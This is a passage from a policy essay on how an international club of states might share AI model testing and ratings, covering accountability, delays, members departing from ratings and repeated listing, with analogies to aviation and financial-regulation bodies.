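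Defenders of dividing the work would answer that a single adjudicator can hide its mistakes more easily, because outsiders can't tell its test results from its political judgment. If each body signed and published its own part, as the FAA and foreign regulators sign their record of discussions, an investigator could find out which one had made a mistake. Voting on one country at a time would prevent another case like Barbados.

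Komaitis argues for spreading the work on the related ground that no single actor should control the knowledge needed to govern AI. A developer would then have to influence several bodies to be sure of a favourable verdict. This protection is weaker if any one body can block a refusal, because the developer then needs to win over only the one most easily influenced.

The defence is least convincing for the importing state, because the tighter the agreed limits, the less its voters can fairly blame it for the result. The state would regain some responsibility if it had the power to suspend a model in an emergency or the right to leave the club.

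### Delay and disobedience

Passing work from one body to another takes time. In the Caldrian example, the process would take nine months: three for testing, three for the panel, one for the importing states to respond and two for an appeal. The panel could shorten this by studying the law while the institutes ran their tests. The club could also let a rating take effect automatically unless an importing state gave reasons within 30 days for choosing a different permitted consequence. Urgent cases would not have to wait, because national regulators would still supervise developers directly. Trager and colleagues regard that as an advantage of their own proposal, since a national regulator can respond quickly to a violation.

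Importing states might also ignore a shared rating, either by being too lenient because they need the model or too harsh because they want to protect a domestic company. A club might deter a small member from being too lenient by threatening to withdraw that member's own certificate, but it might not dare to threaten the country that supplies everyone's models. Excessive harshness is easier to deal with because the refused country has a strong reason to appeal.

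Banning all departures from the rating would go too far, because friendly governments can block a justified verdict, as FATF's failure to list Russia shows. A club could let a member be stricter than the rating for six months if the member published new safety evidence. The panel would have to review the rating before the six months ended, so that the member could not turn a temporary restriction into a permanent trade barrier.

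### Judged twice for the same fault

The reviewed state has reason to fear that it will satisfy one body and still face restrictions from another, and Vanuatu is the clearest example. The EU can reply that its test is wider than FATF's, especially on who really owns companies, so a country can pass one and fail the other. But a government can only fix a problem that somebody has identified, and the extra test is hard to defend if the country stays on the EU's list for years because nobody gets round to removing it.

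The FAA also made its own assessment of whether Mexico complied with ICAO's standards. Both assessments at least used the same standards, and Mexico could work with the FAA on the specific problems the agency had found. An AI club could go further and give each reviewed state a single list of corrections. Every member's restrictions would end 90 days after the panel confirmed that the state had made the corrections, unless a member produced new evidence of danger.

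Such a rule would have to bind the importing states' legislatures as well as their ministries. Parliament's objection in 2024 was lawful, and many elected representatives would resist giving up a similar power over AI. If a club could not persuade them, its members might instead agree to let a legislature delay a removal once, for a few months, and only for the country whose rules that legislature had criticised.
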